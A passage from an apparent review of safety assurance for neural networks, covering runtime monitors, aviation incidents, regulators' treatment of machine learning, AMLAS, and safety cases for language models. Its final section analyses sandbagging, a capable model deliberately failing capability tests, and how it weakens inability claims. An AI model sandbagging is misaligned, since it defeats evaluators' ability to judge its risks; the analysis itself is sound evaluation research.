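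A neural network can serve as the main channel, since engineers can measure P_A by testing without knowing anything about the weights. It would be a poor choice for the monitor, because claiming that the monitor is perfect requires either a very simple design or a proof that covers every case, and perception networks have neither.

### Why false triggering dominates

For an aircraft whose monitor activates an adaptive mode, Rushby gives this upper limit on the risk per flight:

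risk ≤ f·c₁·(C + P_A1·P_B1) + (1 − f)·c₂·P_B2

The subscript 1 refers to failures to act when necessary and 2 to needless action. The terms are:

- f is the proportion of flights on which the aircraft needs the adaptive mode.
- c₁ is the cost of not adapting when the aircraft needs it.
- c₂ is the cost of adapting when it doesn't.
- C is the probability of a fault common to the main channel and the monitor.
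- P_A1 is the probability that the main channel, here the conventional control system, fails on a flight that calls for adaptation.
- P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in the sense that it could fail to trigger when it should.
- P_B2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in the sense that it could trigger when it shouldn't.

Suppose one flight in a million needs adaptation, so f = 10⁻⁶, and either mistake destroys one aircraft. With Littlewood and Rushby's sample values, the first half of the formula gives 10⁻⁶ × 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If P_B2 is also 10⁻², the second half gives almost exactly 10⁻², which is 500 million times as large.

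The sample value for P_A1 is optimistic, because a conventional controller will probably fail on most flights that need adaptation. But this hardly changes the comparison, because only one flight in a million needs adaptation. Even if the monitor never triggered when it should, the first half could not exceed 10⁻⁶. An aircraft with no adaptive mode would have the same risk. So if the costs are equal, adding the adaptive mode is certain to make flying safer only if P_B2 is below about 10⁻⁶. With P_B2 = 10⁻⁴, the limit on the risk is about 100 times what it would be without the adaptive mode.

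The formula treats an imperfect monitor as if it triggered needlessly on every flight. Littlewood and Rushby make the requirement less severe by including a separate factor for how often this happens, and suggest that testing could show a value of around 10⁻³. With a P_B2 of 10⁻³, the product would fall to 10⁻⁶, which only breaks even in this example.

Engineers can also reduce c₂. If the adaptive mode would crash a healthy aircraft only once in 1,000 needless activations, P_B2 can be 1,000 times larger. The choice of adaptive technology affects c₂. To justify a low value, engineers have to show that the adaptive part flies an undamaged aircraft acceptably. For a network, they have to test it or prove limits on its output. For a controller with three gains, they might get the same evidence with less work, but the formula is the same.

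### American Airlines flight 903

On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 slowed after levelling off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from American accident investigators to the FAA, the stall warning activated, and the aircraft rolled steeply left and right and lost more than 3,000 feet. The computers driving the main cockpit displays were designed to detect unreliable data, and they reset and tested themselves if the roll angle appeared to change by more than 40 degrees per second.

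The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The captain said the displays disappeared for two to three seconds. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". According to the NTSB's letter, standby indicators for attitude, airspeed and altitude remained available, although Rushby describes the event as the loss of all instruments. The pilots regained control, and one passenger was seriously hurt.

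The monitor in this case was conventional software, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that it did not fail, since it checked for a roll rate above 40 degrees per second and found one. The error was in using the roll rate as a sign of bad data, so proving the code perfect would not have removed the danger. In his 2009 slides, Rushby counts such a flawed choice as the most likely imperfection in a monitor. The 2012 paper treats it separately, because a sign such as the roll rate may indicate the intended event well in some situations and badly in others. Engineers therefore have to estimate how reliable the sign is, and a claim of perfection covers only the code that checks it.

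The NTSB asked for a software change that would prevent such resets during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby doubted that a much better monitor was possible with the data available, and suggested larger changes such as checksums, which show directly whether data were corrupted in transit. A monitor for wing damage could face a similar ambiguity, since readings of a violent roll might come from damage, turbulence or a faulty sensor.

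Engineers can sometimes find a better warning sign to monitor by going back to the safety case. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not send its commands. The aircraft suppressed a separate low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored the distribution of fuel among the tanks. A safety case for the fuel system would surely contain a claim about this, and an uneven distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight.

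### The pedestrian whom nobody detected

An aircraft has instruments that measure roll rate and fuel, so a monitor can check the readings against limits no matter how the controller works. For a pedestrian detector, the safety claim is that it has found everyone near the car. To check this directly, a monitor would need to know where the people are, which is the information the detector is supposed to provide.

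Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how this problem affects an otherwise workable monitor. They studied a neural network that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In development tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. Their monitor updates the confidence in this rate during operation. It checks ten video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Confidence rises gradually over frames without violations and drops immediately after a violation.

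To count missed cones, the monitor compares the network's output with the cones' true positions, which the driving simulator provides but a car on a real road would not have. The threshold is also lenient, since a network that missed four of every ten cones in every frame would never cause a violation. Herd and Heinemann report no rates of false alarms or missed violations for the monitor, so the experiment shows how the confidence would respond to good information about errors, but not how well a car could obtain that information.

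Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's monitor doesn't need true positions because it estimates how reliable the detector is likely to be under current conditions. It uses a Bayesian network to combine measurements such as fog and lighting with uncertainties about the neural network and its data, then calculates a confidence score and its variance. A low score could justify slowing down, but it can't identify a particular person the car should brake for. The detector can still miss a pedestrian in clear weather when the score is high.

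Out-of-distribution monitors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, have the same limitation. Their alarms are also hard to use when unfamiliar images are rare because, as with the adaptive mode, false triggering becomes the bigger problem. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 images it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. At 30 camera images a second, that is about one and a half false alarms every second. Engineers could require an alarm to persist for several images, but successive images are so similar that many false alarms would persist too, and the delay would leave less distance for braking.

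Engineers can give the monitor a separate sensor, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and detects solid objects without classifying them. The monitor can then check whether the camera network has missed something in the car's path. How much this helps depends on the common causes in C. If heavy snow hides one pedestrian in 1,000 from both sensors, the car will miss at least that many, however good the network and the monitor are.

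A hand-written detector that used the same camera would need the second sensor just as much.

### How much should safety depend on the network?

Some engineers conclude from such problems that safety should depend as little as possible on learned components. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI and machine learning. They also argue that testing alone is insufficient. In a 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they argue that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems contain more AI, and that this is the wrong direction.

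Winther and Fredriksen agree and add a practical argument. To make an AI component provably safe, developers have to restrict its design or its learning, and so give up some of the performance that made it attractive. If another part of the system ensures safety, they can use the most capable AI available. In a plant with an independent shutdown system, for example, engineers only have to show that the new AI controller and its monitor can't interfere with the shutdown system.

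Others focus on evidence about the learned component itself. The patterns by Picardi and colleagues turn safety requirements into requirements on the training data. AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, is a six-stage method for gathering evidence while developers build a machine learning component. The case for this approach is strongest where nothing else in the system can perform the component's function. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI needs its own evidence when it is a key part of how the system achieves safety.

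The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often engineers can avoid that situation. Winther and Fredriksen think they often can, even in a car. They suggest that a cable under the road could keep the car in its lane, though this would work only on roads that have one, and that lidar or radar with simple rules could prevent collisions. The collision rules are more promising, because a car that brakes for any solid object in its path doesn't have to recognise pedestrians. But a child on the kerb isn't in the car's path yet. If the child runs out 5 metres ahead, a car going 30 km/h on a slippery road can't stop in time, because it needs about 15 metres. To slow down earlier, the car has to recognise the child and anticipate what the child might do, and developers use learned components for that.

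In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a vehicle needs an accurate model of its surroundings to choose safe behaviour, and that machine learning usually builds this model. On the dependability view, nobody can assure the model's accuracy. A trusted controller that takes over from the AI also needs to know where the obstacles are, so it adds little protection if it has to rely on the same model.

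Even an imperfect guard reduces what engineers have to show about the network. Suppose the safety target allows missed pedestrians to cause a collision in at most one encounter in a million, and a lidar guard prevents nine out of ten such collisions, regardless of why the network missed the person. The network may then miss one pedestrian in 100,000 instead of one in a million. By the simple rule for failure-free tests, engineers need 300,000 representative encounters without a miss instead of three million. They still need evidence, which the guard doesn't provide, that the test encounters represent the people the car will meet.

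## Do standards and regulators treat neural networks as a separate kind?

A regulator who receives evidence about a learned component has to decide which rules apply before judging whether the evidence is good enough. Regulators can extend the existing rules to neural networks, add requirements for anything that learned its behaviour from data, or single out only the systems that keep learning in service. Most combine these approaches, often keeping the existing rules and adding new guidance under them.

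### Old regulations and new guidance at the FAA

American regulations for aircraft equipment mostly specify the results a system must achieve. It must perform its intended function and must not introduce an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. Regulators relied on these rules when software first entered aircraft designs. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the FAA expects them to be adequate for "learned AI" as well. It distinguishes these systems, which finish training before service and then stay fixed, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service.

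This distinction determines what the FAA can approve. If a carmaker's frozen detector flew, engineers could assess that version and then each retrained version in turn. A system that learns in flight has no fixed version, so the assurance has to address the learning. The FAA thinks this may require new regulations, such as recurrent certification, and leaves the matter to research for now. This criterion puts the fuel gauge and the pedestrian detector in one category and drone N, whose network learns in flight, in the other. Drone G joins drone N if adjusting three gains counts as learning.

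The guidance below the regulations treats neural networks differently. The FAA says that learning breaks the links between general and detailed requirements, because the lowest-level requirements are the trained algorithm. It concludes that the existing guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate even for learned AI, which does not change after training. The FAA-funded study of 2016 had expressed less concern about fixed networks, but its example was a fuel gauge with a complete reference.

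The agency plans to treat the trained model as a mathematical function that needs new methods, and the code that runs it as ordinary software. The York group made nearly the same division in 2007, between learned rules and the engine that runs them.

The plan is far from a complete set of rules. The FAA scheduled two draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but set no date for the advisory circulars that would give applicants a standard route to approval. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. Companies negotiate criteria with the agency for each project, preferably starting with functions whose failure would do little harm.

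### Three properties and a runway

One candidate for a more general route is the Overarching Properties, which the FAA developed with NASA and industry. A product is acceptable if engineers can show that it has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what people want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the specification requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
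- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

These definitions don't mention learning, and engineers have applied them to an auxiliary power unit and a code generator. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, applies them to a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. Three cameras feed three networks, which each estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A conventional flight management system combines the estimates and steers the aircraft. The study assigns the system to Level A, the strictest level, because a failure could be catastrophic. Its conclusions are not FAA policy.

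Intent and Correctness carry over with some changes. Part of the specification becomes a requirement on data. For example, the training images must include every known, non-malicious variation that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Engineers must also keep the data used to develop the network separate from the data used to approve it.

The example network shows why the first of these matters. Its developers shrank simulated runway images to 8 by 16 pixels and trained one version on about 179,000 of them, taken from mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast days. That version's mean squared error on test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. A version trained only on afternoon images had an error of 68.9 at night.

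Innocuity is harder to show. Structural coverage analysis can provide evidence of it for ordinary code but not for a network, so Paul and colleagues list the ways the network could contribute to a hazard. They require either the network's own requirements or those of a downstream component to address each one. If the list is complete, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact, but they acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove.

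Any safety case that deals with hazards one by one relies on the same assumption. But for conventional software, inspecting the parts provides an independent check. A neural network lacks that check, so its safety argument depends more heavily on the list of hazards.

The downstream requirement in the example also offers limited protection. It requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If all three networks make the same mistake at night, their estimates will agree and the system will announce nothing. Paul and colleagues offer the redundancy only as a simple illustration, and they list detecting a network's failures at run time as an unsolved problem. They also don't know how to quantify a network's failure probability the way engineers quantify a conventional sensor's.

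### Europe's limits on learning and criticality

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also leaves the principles of safety assessment unchanged in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. Existing guidance still covers the conventional parts of a system. But EASA considers existing development methods unsuited to the learning process, so it adds "learning assurance" for that.

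Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W, which adds steps between the usual requirements and the usual final verification. In these steps, developers prepare the data, plan the training, train the model and test the result. They then transfer the model to the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the transfer might change its behaviour. The report came from a partnership between EASA and Daedalean, a company developing machine learning avionics, so it reflects what at least one developer considered workable.

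EASA's additional limits are stricter than any that conventional software faces. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, only in components at Level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which has no labels, the limit is Level D. In conventional systems, designers may assign a lower level to items when independent parts back each other up, but EASA won't allow this inside a machine learning component. The runway system would be ineligible because it is at Level A.

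As a step toward law, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, a second notice was to follow in 2026 and apply these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. In September, EASA (2026) still described the first notice as a proposal. That notice doesn't permit learning during operation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that developers should instead train offline and introduce each new model through a documented change process.

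The third issue of the concept paper, which EASA released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge and need not learn anything (EASA, 2026). EASA's category is thus becoming "AI", which is wider than systems with opaque weights. EASA had already said that it didn't intend to cover rule-based algorithms with existing certification, and that it would have to define a boundary for each technique.

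### An industry standard with a narrow entrance

Regulators prefer to refer to industry standards for the details. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been working on one for machine learning since 2019, ARP6983/ED-324, which is still a draft. According to their presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

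The first edition of the standard will cover only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to Level C. SAE International and EUROCAE say these restrictions protect against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee says the standard fills a gap while leaving the existing system-level standards in place, and it considers a deployed model to be software, either qualified or not. A gap analysis for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027.

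EUROCAE makes neural networks sound more different from conventional software than they are when it contrasts AI with other avionics software by its "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The first edition admits only frozen networks, and the FAA describes fixed implementations as deterministic. Engineers can't easily predict how a frozen network will respond to an input they haven't tried, but that doesn't make it non-deterministic.

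### Sorting by available evidence

Carmakers already had two relevant standards when ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough. A neural-network detector that misses a child in fog has no broken part, so it falls mainly under ISO 21448, as would a hand-written detector with the same weakness. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both standards and adds guidance on AI, including how to manage data sets and construct an assurance argument. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard.

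For industrial and other safety systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) takes an approach closer to an engineer's question. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to what assurance methods exist:

| Class | Can engineers use existing functional safety standards? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes |
| II | Not fully, but they can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough |
| III | No, and they know of no adequate set of additional methods |

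A separate scale describes how the system uses the AI. At one end, the AI makes automatic decisions within a safety function. At the other, it has no role in safety, and the design isolates it from everything that affects safety. Nobody has to solve the problem of assuring a Class III network that only recommends music in a car.

These classes don't correspond to technologies. A small network whose outputs engineers can check over the whole operating range might be in Class I or II, while a large one for recognising pedestrians might be in Class III. A network can also change class with its weights unchanged if someone develops a better verification tool. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that sets them.

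### AMLAS stage by stage

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS; Hawkins et al., 2021) is the fullest argument pattern for learned components. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument, and these parts fit into the safety case for the whole system. For the pedestrian detector, the stages might go as follows.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers take a safety requirement from the hazard analysis of the car and assign part of it to the detector, for instance that it must find anyone in the car's path from at least 15 metres away.
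2. **Requirements.** They translate this into measurable performance, such as a maximum miss rate, and into robustness, such as a range of lighting and body positions. They then justify the translation.
3. **Data.** They specify what the images must contain and show that the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They keep separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
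4. **Learning.** They choose a type of model, train it, test it internally and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** They check the finished model against the stage 2 requirements, using data that the developers haven't seen and, where possible, formal proofs.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model, test the complete system, and show that it tolerates the wrong outputs that will still occur.

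The table compares these requirements with those for other systems. The gain-tuning controller is the one on drone G, and the genetic algorithm finds a design that engineers then freeze.

| Stage | Hand-written software | Gain-tuning controller | Genetic algorithm's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Seldom | Yes, but for live signals | If recorded cases determine the score |
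| Learning | No | Yes, for the adaptation rule | Yes, for the search |
| Verification | Yes | Yes, for every state it could learn | Yes |
| Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Scoping, requirements, verification and deployment apply to any software, and the learning stage applies to any adaptive system. The data stage is the most distinctive, but it is needed because the system learns from examples, so it would also apply to a Bayesian network with probabilities estimated from labelled cases. Drone G has a version of it too, since a controller that adapts to uninformative signals fits the noise. None of the stages requires anyone to explain what a weight means. AMLAS instead requires more evidence about the data and the behaviour, so it is subject to the limits of testing.

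The order of the stages suits a frozen network better than drone G, whose controller keeps learning in flight. Nobody is there to verify the controller again as it changes, so its engineers need a Lyapunov proof or limits on the gains before deployment.

### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators have a partial way to approve a product that will change. Under a law from December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled software, from December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Plans can cover updates that the software makes automatically as well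 as those that people make.

Suppose a program finds bleeding in brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it each year with images from new scanners. The plan might require every new version to find at least 90% of bleeds in a fixed test set. If the old version found 920 out of 1,000 and the new one finds 930, the update passes, even if the new version misses 40 bleeds that the old one found and finds 50 that the old one missed. The plan can limit such new errors, but only if someone thinks of this before the first approval.

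The law covers medical devices in general, so a maker could use a plan for a device that doesn't use machine learning. In effect, the FDA approves a rule for changing the product, along with the tests that limit the outcome. Engineers do something similar when they prove that an adaptive controller can't leave a safe set, though their evidence is usually stronger.

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, similarly defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs. Under the definition, such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but doesn't have to, so a frozen network can qualify. The recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. Drone G is hard to classify because people wrote its formula and adaptation rule, but flight data determine its gains.

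Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act therefore permits learning after sale in principle, whereas EASA's proposal for aviation currently doesn't.

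The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. EASA explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the regulation under which the agency works, and that NPA 2025-07 is the agency's response. The details may still change, because the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposes amendments to both the Act and that regulation.

### Where the lines fall

| Body or document | Status | Where it draws the line |
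|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Version I, July 2024 | Between systems that stop learning before service and systems that don't, with new guidance for both |
| Paul and colleagues on Overarching Properties | Research report, July 2026 | Around pretrained networks, with existing standards available for the conventional parts |
| EASA specifications | Proposal, November 2025 | Around AI, with no learning in operation |
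| EUROCAE and SAE standard | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Around supervised learning that stops before service, up to Level C |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, 2024 | Around AI in road vehicles, as an addition to existing standards |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, 2024 | Between technologies with and without adequate assurance methods |
| FDA guidance | Final, December 2024 | Between changes inside and outside an authorised plan |
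| EU AI Act | In force, August 2024 | Around systems that infer how to produce outputs, with extra duties if they learn after sale |

Most rows treat learning in service as a special case, partly because of how approval works. A certificate normally applies to a particular design, so if a product changes its own design, the regulator has no fixed design to certify. That difficulty is real, but it is a poor guide to how strong the safety argument is. If drone G's engineers can prove that the aircraft is stable for every permitted value of its three gains, they may have better evidence than the developers of a frozen detector. European regulators could still exclude the drone and consider the detector.

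EASA explains the limit at Level C in a similar way, citing limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods for the most critical uses, and it intends to revisit the limit. If engineers rounded the inputs of a fuel-gauge network and copied all its possible outputs into a lookup table, the network and the table would give identical readings, so any test of one would be a test of the other. The limit clearly applies to the network, but it would apply to the table only if the regulator classified components by where their numbers came from rather than by what they are.

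Traceability is closer to an engineering difference, because conventional arguments include a tracing step that arguments for networks generally lack. The FAA, EASA and the SAE and EUROCAE committee all raise this difficulty. Their views are not independent, since regulators contribute to the committee, and Paul and colleagues cite the FAA's roadmap on this point. Still, attempts to apply structural coverage to networks have shown that the difficulty is real. But a circuit that a genetic algorithm assembled from small pieces could present the same difficulty, and none of these bodies has written a separate standard for such circuits. EASA reports that learning techniques predominate in the applications it receives from industry, so it needed rules for those techniques first.

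## Do general-purpose AI models break the resemblance altogether?

The fuel gauge, the pedestrian detector and the flight controllers each do one job. Large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini take instructions in ordinary words on almost any subject, and given tools, they can also search files and write and run programs. Developers train these general-purpose models mainly to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then train them further to follow instructions. The weights normally stay fixed between releases, so each model is formally a frozen network, like the one in the fuel gauge.

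### Three reasons to expect a different argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and concluded that traditional safety-case reasoning is not enough for general-purpose AI models. Three of its reasons are most relevant here. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying this beforehand. Evaluators often have no agreed correct answers to test against. And a supplier may change its model without notifying the companies that build products on it.

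Late discovery also occurs with controllers that learn in the air and with genetic algorithms. But whatever drone N learns, it can only move its control surfaces, and the ACAS Xu networks can only give one of five recommendations. Engineers can work out what each of these outputs would do to the aircraft. A language model that writes 100 words, with 10,000 words to choose from each time, has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible answers, too many to list for a hazard analysis. Some are programs that could affect other computers.

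Designers can make the list short again by restricting the model's output. If the software accepts only a whole-number score from 1 to 5, the hazard analysis has five cases, whatever else the model could have written. The difficulty therefore depends on how much freedom the surrounding system gives the model, and it is greatest for agents, which choose and carry out their own sequences of actions.

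Lee and colleagues' case study deals with the lack of right answers by using an argument close to an old one. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and a pilot system replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because no bid has a definitively correct score, Lee and colleagues argued that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the model. Their argument is the York group's claim that a new system is at least as safe as a conventional one, supported by back-to-back comparison.

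The evidence is fairly weak. The case study's 5% limit for acceptable inconsistency would have allowed inconsistency to rise two-thirds above the human level. Consistent choices can also be wrong, because a person and a model that both favour well-written bids will agree and may both choose the wrong supplier. But the pedestrian detector had no complete reference either, and neither did the York group's drone once it was too damaged for conventional control.

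The problem with the supplier's updates lies more in the contract than in the use of a neural network. Airlines load new navigation data from suppliers every 28 days, which is safe because they know which edition is on board and can check it first. A company can get similar control over a language model by running a fixed copy on its own computers, or by buying access to a version that the supplier promises not to change. If it does neither, it can't tell which version of the model its evidence applies to. A lookup table that a supplier hosted and edited remotely would create the same problem.

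Lee and colleagues argue that there has been a change in where uncertainty lies and when people have to deal with it. They don't claim that uncertainty itself is new. One shift they identify, from justifying a design to justifying behaviour, resembles the York group's preference for product arguments. Of the three reasons, only the first seems to require something missing from the safety case for a controller or a detector, and only when the model's output is open-ended.

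### Which arguments have developers borrowed?

Lee and colleagues sort the arguments that people make about AI systems into types. Most have a close relative in older safety cases.

| Type of argument | What it asserts | Nearest relative |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | The system is no worse than an accepted alternative | York's "at least as safe" claim |
| Barrier | If one safeguard fails, another prevents the harm | Two shutdown channels in a nuclear plant |
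| Threshold-based | The estimated risk is below a set limit | A maximum failure rate per flight hour |
| Guideline-based | The developers followed a recognised framework | Process arguments |
| Root-cause | Engineers found the cause of a failure and removed it | Accident investigation |
| Control | The system has a dangerous ability but can't use it | Hard limits on a controller's commands |
| Intrinsic | The system lacks the dangerous ability, or refuses to use it | Physical limits, in part |

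The last type combines a claim that the model refuses harmful requests with a claim that it is unable to cause the harm, and engineers should keep the two apart. Someone who never learned to drive and someone who refuses to drive after drinking will both stay out of the driver's seat, but different events could change that. Refusal is a behaviour, which evaluators can test on a sample of requests. The inability claim is stronger because, if it is true, the model could not cause the harm whatever anyone asked of it, even if its refusals failed.

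Developers already publish arguments of this sort. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment with numbered claims, as a safety case would. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which is close to an inability claim. Another concerns severe misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues, partly from its experience with earlier models, that its new ones are unlikely to have this fault without the company detecting it. This inference from earlier models is the same as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation from a run of past successes.

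### Working an inability claim down to its evidence

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't break into a well-defended company network without an expert's help. The argument might run as follows.

1. The model can't carry out such a break-in without an expert.
2. Every such break-in has several necessary stages, and the model can't complete at least one of them.
3. The test tasks for that stage are no harder than the real thing, so a model that can't do the tasks can't do the stage.
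4. The evaluators gave the model the tools, instructions and time that a determined user could give it.
5. The model failed in all 100 attempts.

Claim 1 follows logically from claim 2, since nobody can complete a process while failing at a necessary stage. Every step below that is empirical. Even the evidence in claim 5 is weaker than it looks. The usual rule for failure-free tests, applied here to successes instead of failures, means that 100 failed attempts put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the chance of success per attempt. At 3%, a user who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

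Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives a real example of a similar claim. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. If that scarcity is the main obstacle, the model doesn't make new weapons of this kind much easier to develop. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept its biological safeguards in place for the version on general release, so it didn't rely on the model's inability alone.

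*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For the break-in claim, one successful run without expert help would be enough. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. For example, a real attacker might have a way around the supposedly necessary stage. The test tasks might be harder than the real stage, or the evaluators might have given poor instructions. Someone might later train the model further or connect it to better tools. The model might also have failed tasks it was able to do.

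Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

weight of evidence = (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

Here P(e|c) is the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e|not c) is its probability if c is false. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to numbers, but numbers make the problem with inability claims easy to see. A model that lacks the ability will fail all 100 attempts. Suppose a capable model using its full ability would fail them all only 5% of the time. The weight is then 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. An evaluator who began with 50:50 odds would now be 95% confident in the claim.

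Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a capable model would hold back throughout the test. The probability that it fails every attempt rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, the weight falls to about 0.10, and the evaluator ends up only 55% confident. Even with unlimited attempts, the weight reaches only 0.11.

Researchers call this holding back "sandbagging". According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was no evidence at that time that they did so spontaneously. The 80% is therefore only an illustration, and would be much too high as an estimate for the models in that report. Evaluators still need a good reason to think that the true figure is small.

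Claims about what ordinary machines can't do don't have this weakness. Engineers know an actuator's maximum force from its design, and they can measure a car's top speed because they know when the accelerator is on the floor. Laboratories already infer limits from failed attempts when they rate safes by how long skilled people with specified tools fail to open them, but those people are trying to get in. In a language model test, the model being tested also makes the attempts, and evaluators have no equivalent of the accelerator's position to check whether it is performing as well as it can.

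### One argument for the whole system

In 2025, a York group that included McDermid, who co-wrote the 2007 outline, proposed a single argument for AI systems of any capability, called the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"). It treats safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy (balanced), connects the technical, social and ethical reasoning (integrated), and follows established safety practice, such as judging risk in context and matching the effort to the risk (grounded). All of this applies equally to a system containing a narrow detector and one containing a general-purpose model. The parts aimed particularly at general-purpose models concern the new hazardous behaviours that come with advanced capabilities and the open-ended settings in which companies deploy these models.

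Work on a driving system that follows instructions gives some idea of how far an existing method can be extended. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for SimLingo, which runs in a simulator and combines camera images with instructions in ordinary language. They started with the car industry's usual hazard analysis, which rates how severe, likely and controllable each hazardous event is, and used it to examine what a dangerous instruction could lead to in nine driving situations, such as crossing a junction, overtaking and reversing. They then added the outcomes of safe instructions. This produced two new argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

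A passenger can say anything to this car, and no list of instructions can separate the safe from the dangerous, because "reverse" may be safe or deadly depending on whether someone is behind the car. But the outputs are still steering and speed, so engineers can still specify which movements are dangerous, and a separate guard can block some of them regardless of what the passenger said. In this case, a general-purpose model adds hazards to the safety case without changing its form.

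Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* supports the same conclusion. 赵 (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on safety terminology, sums up the position that engineers should make their claims about a deployed system with a definite use, operating domain, boundary and risk owner, and should design it to need little trust in the AI. Lee and colleagues agree in part, since they also hold that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from the prompts, tools and working practices around it.

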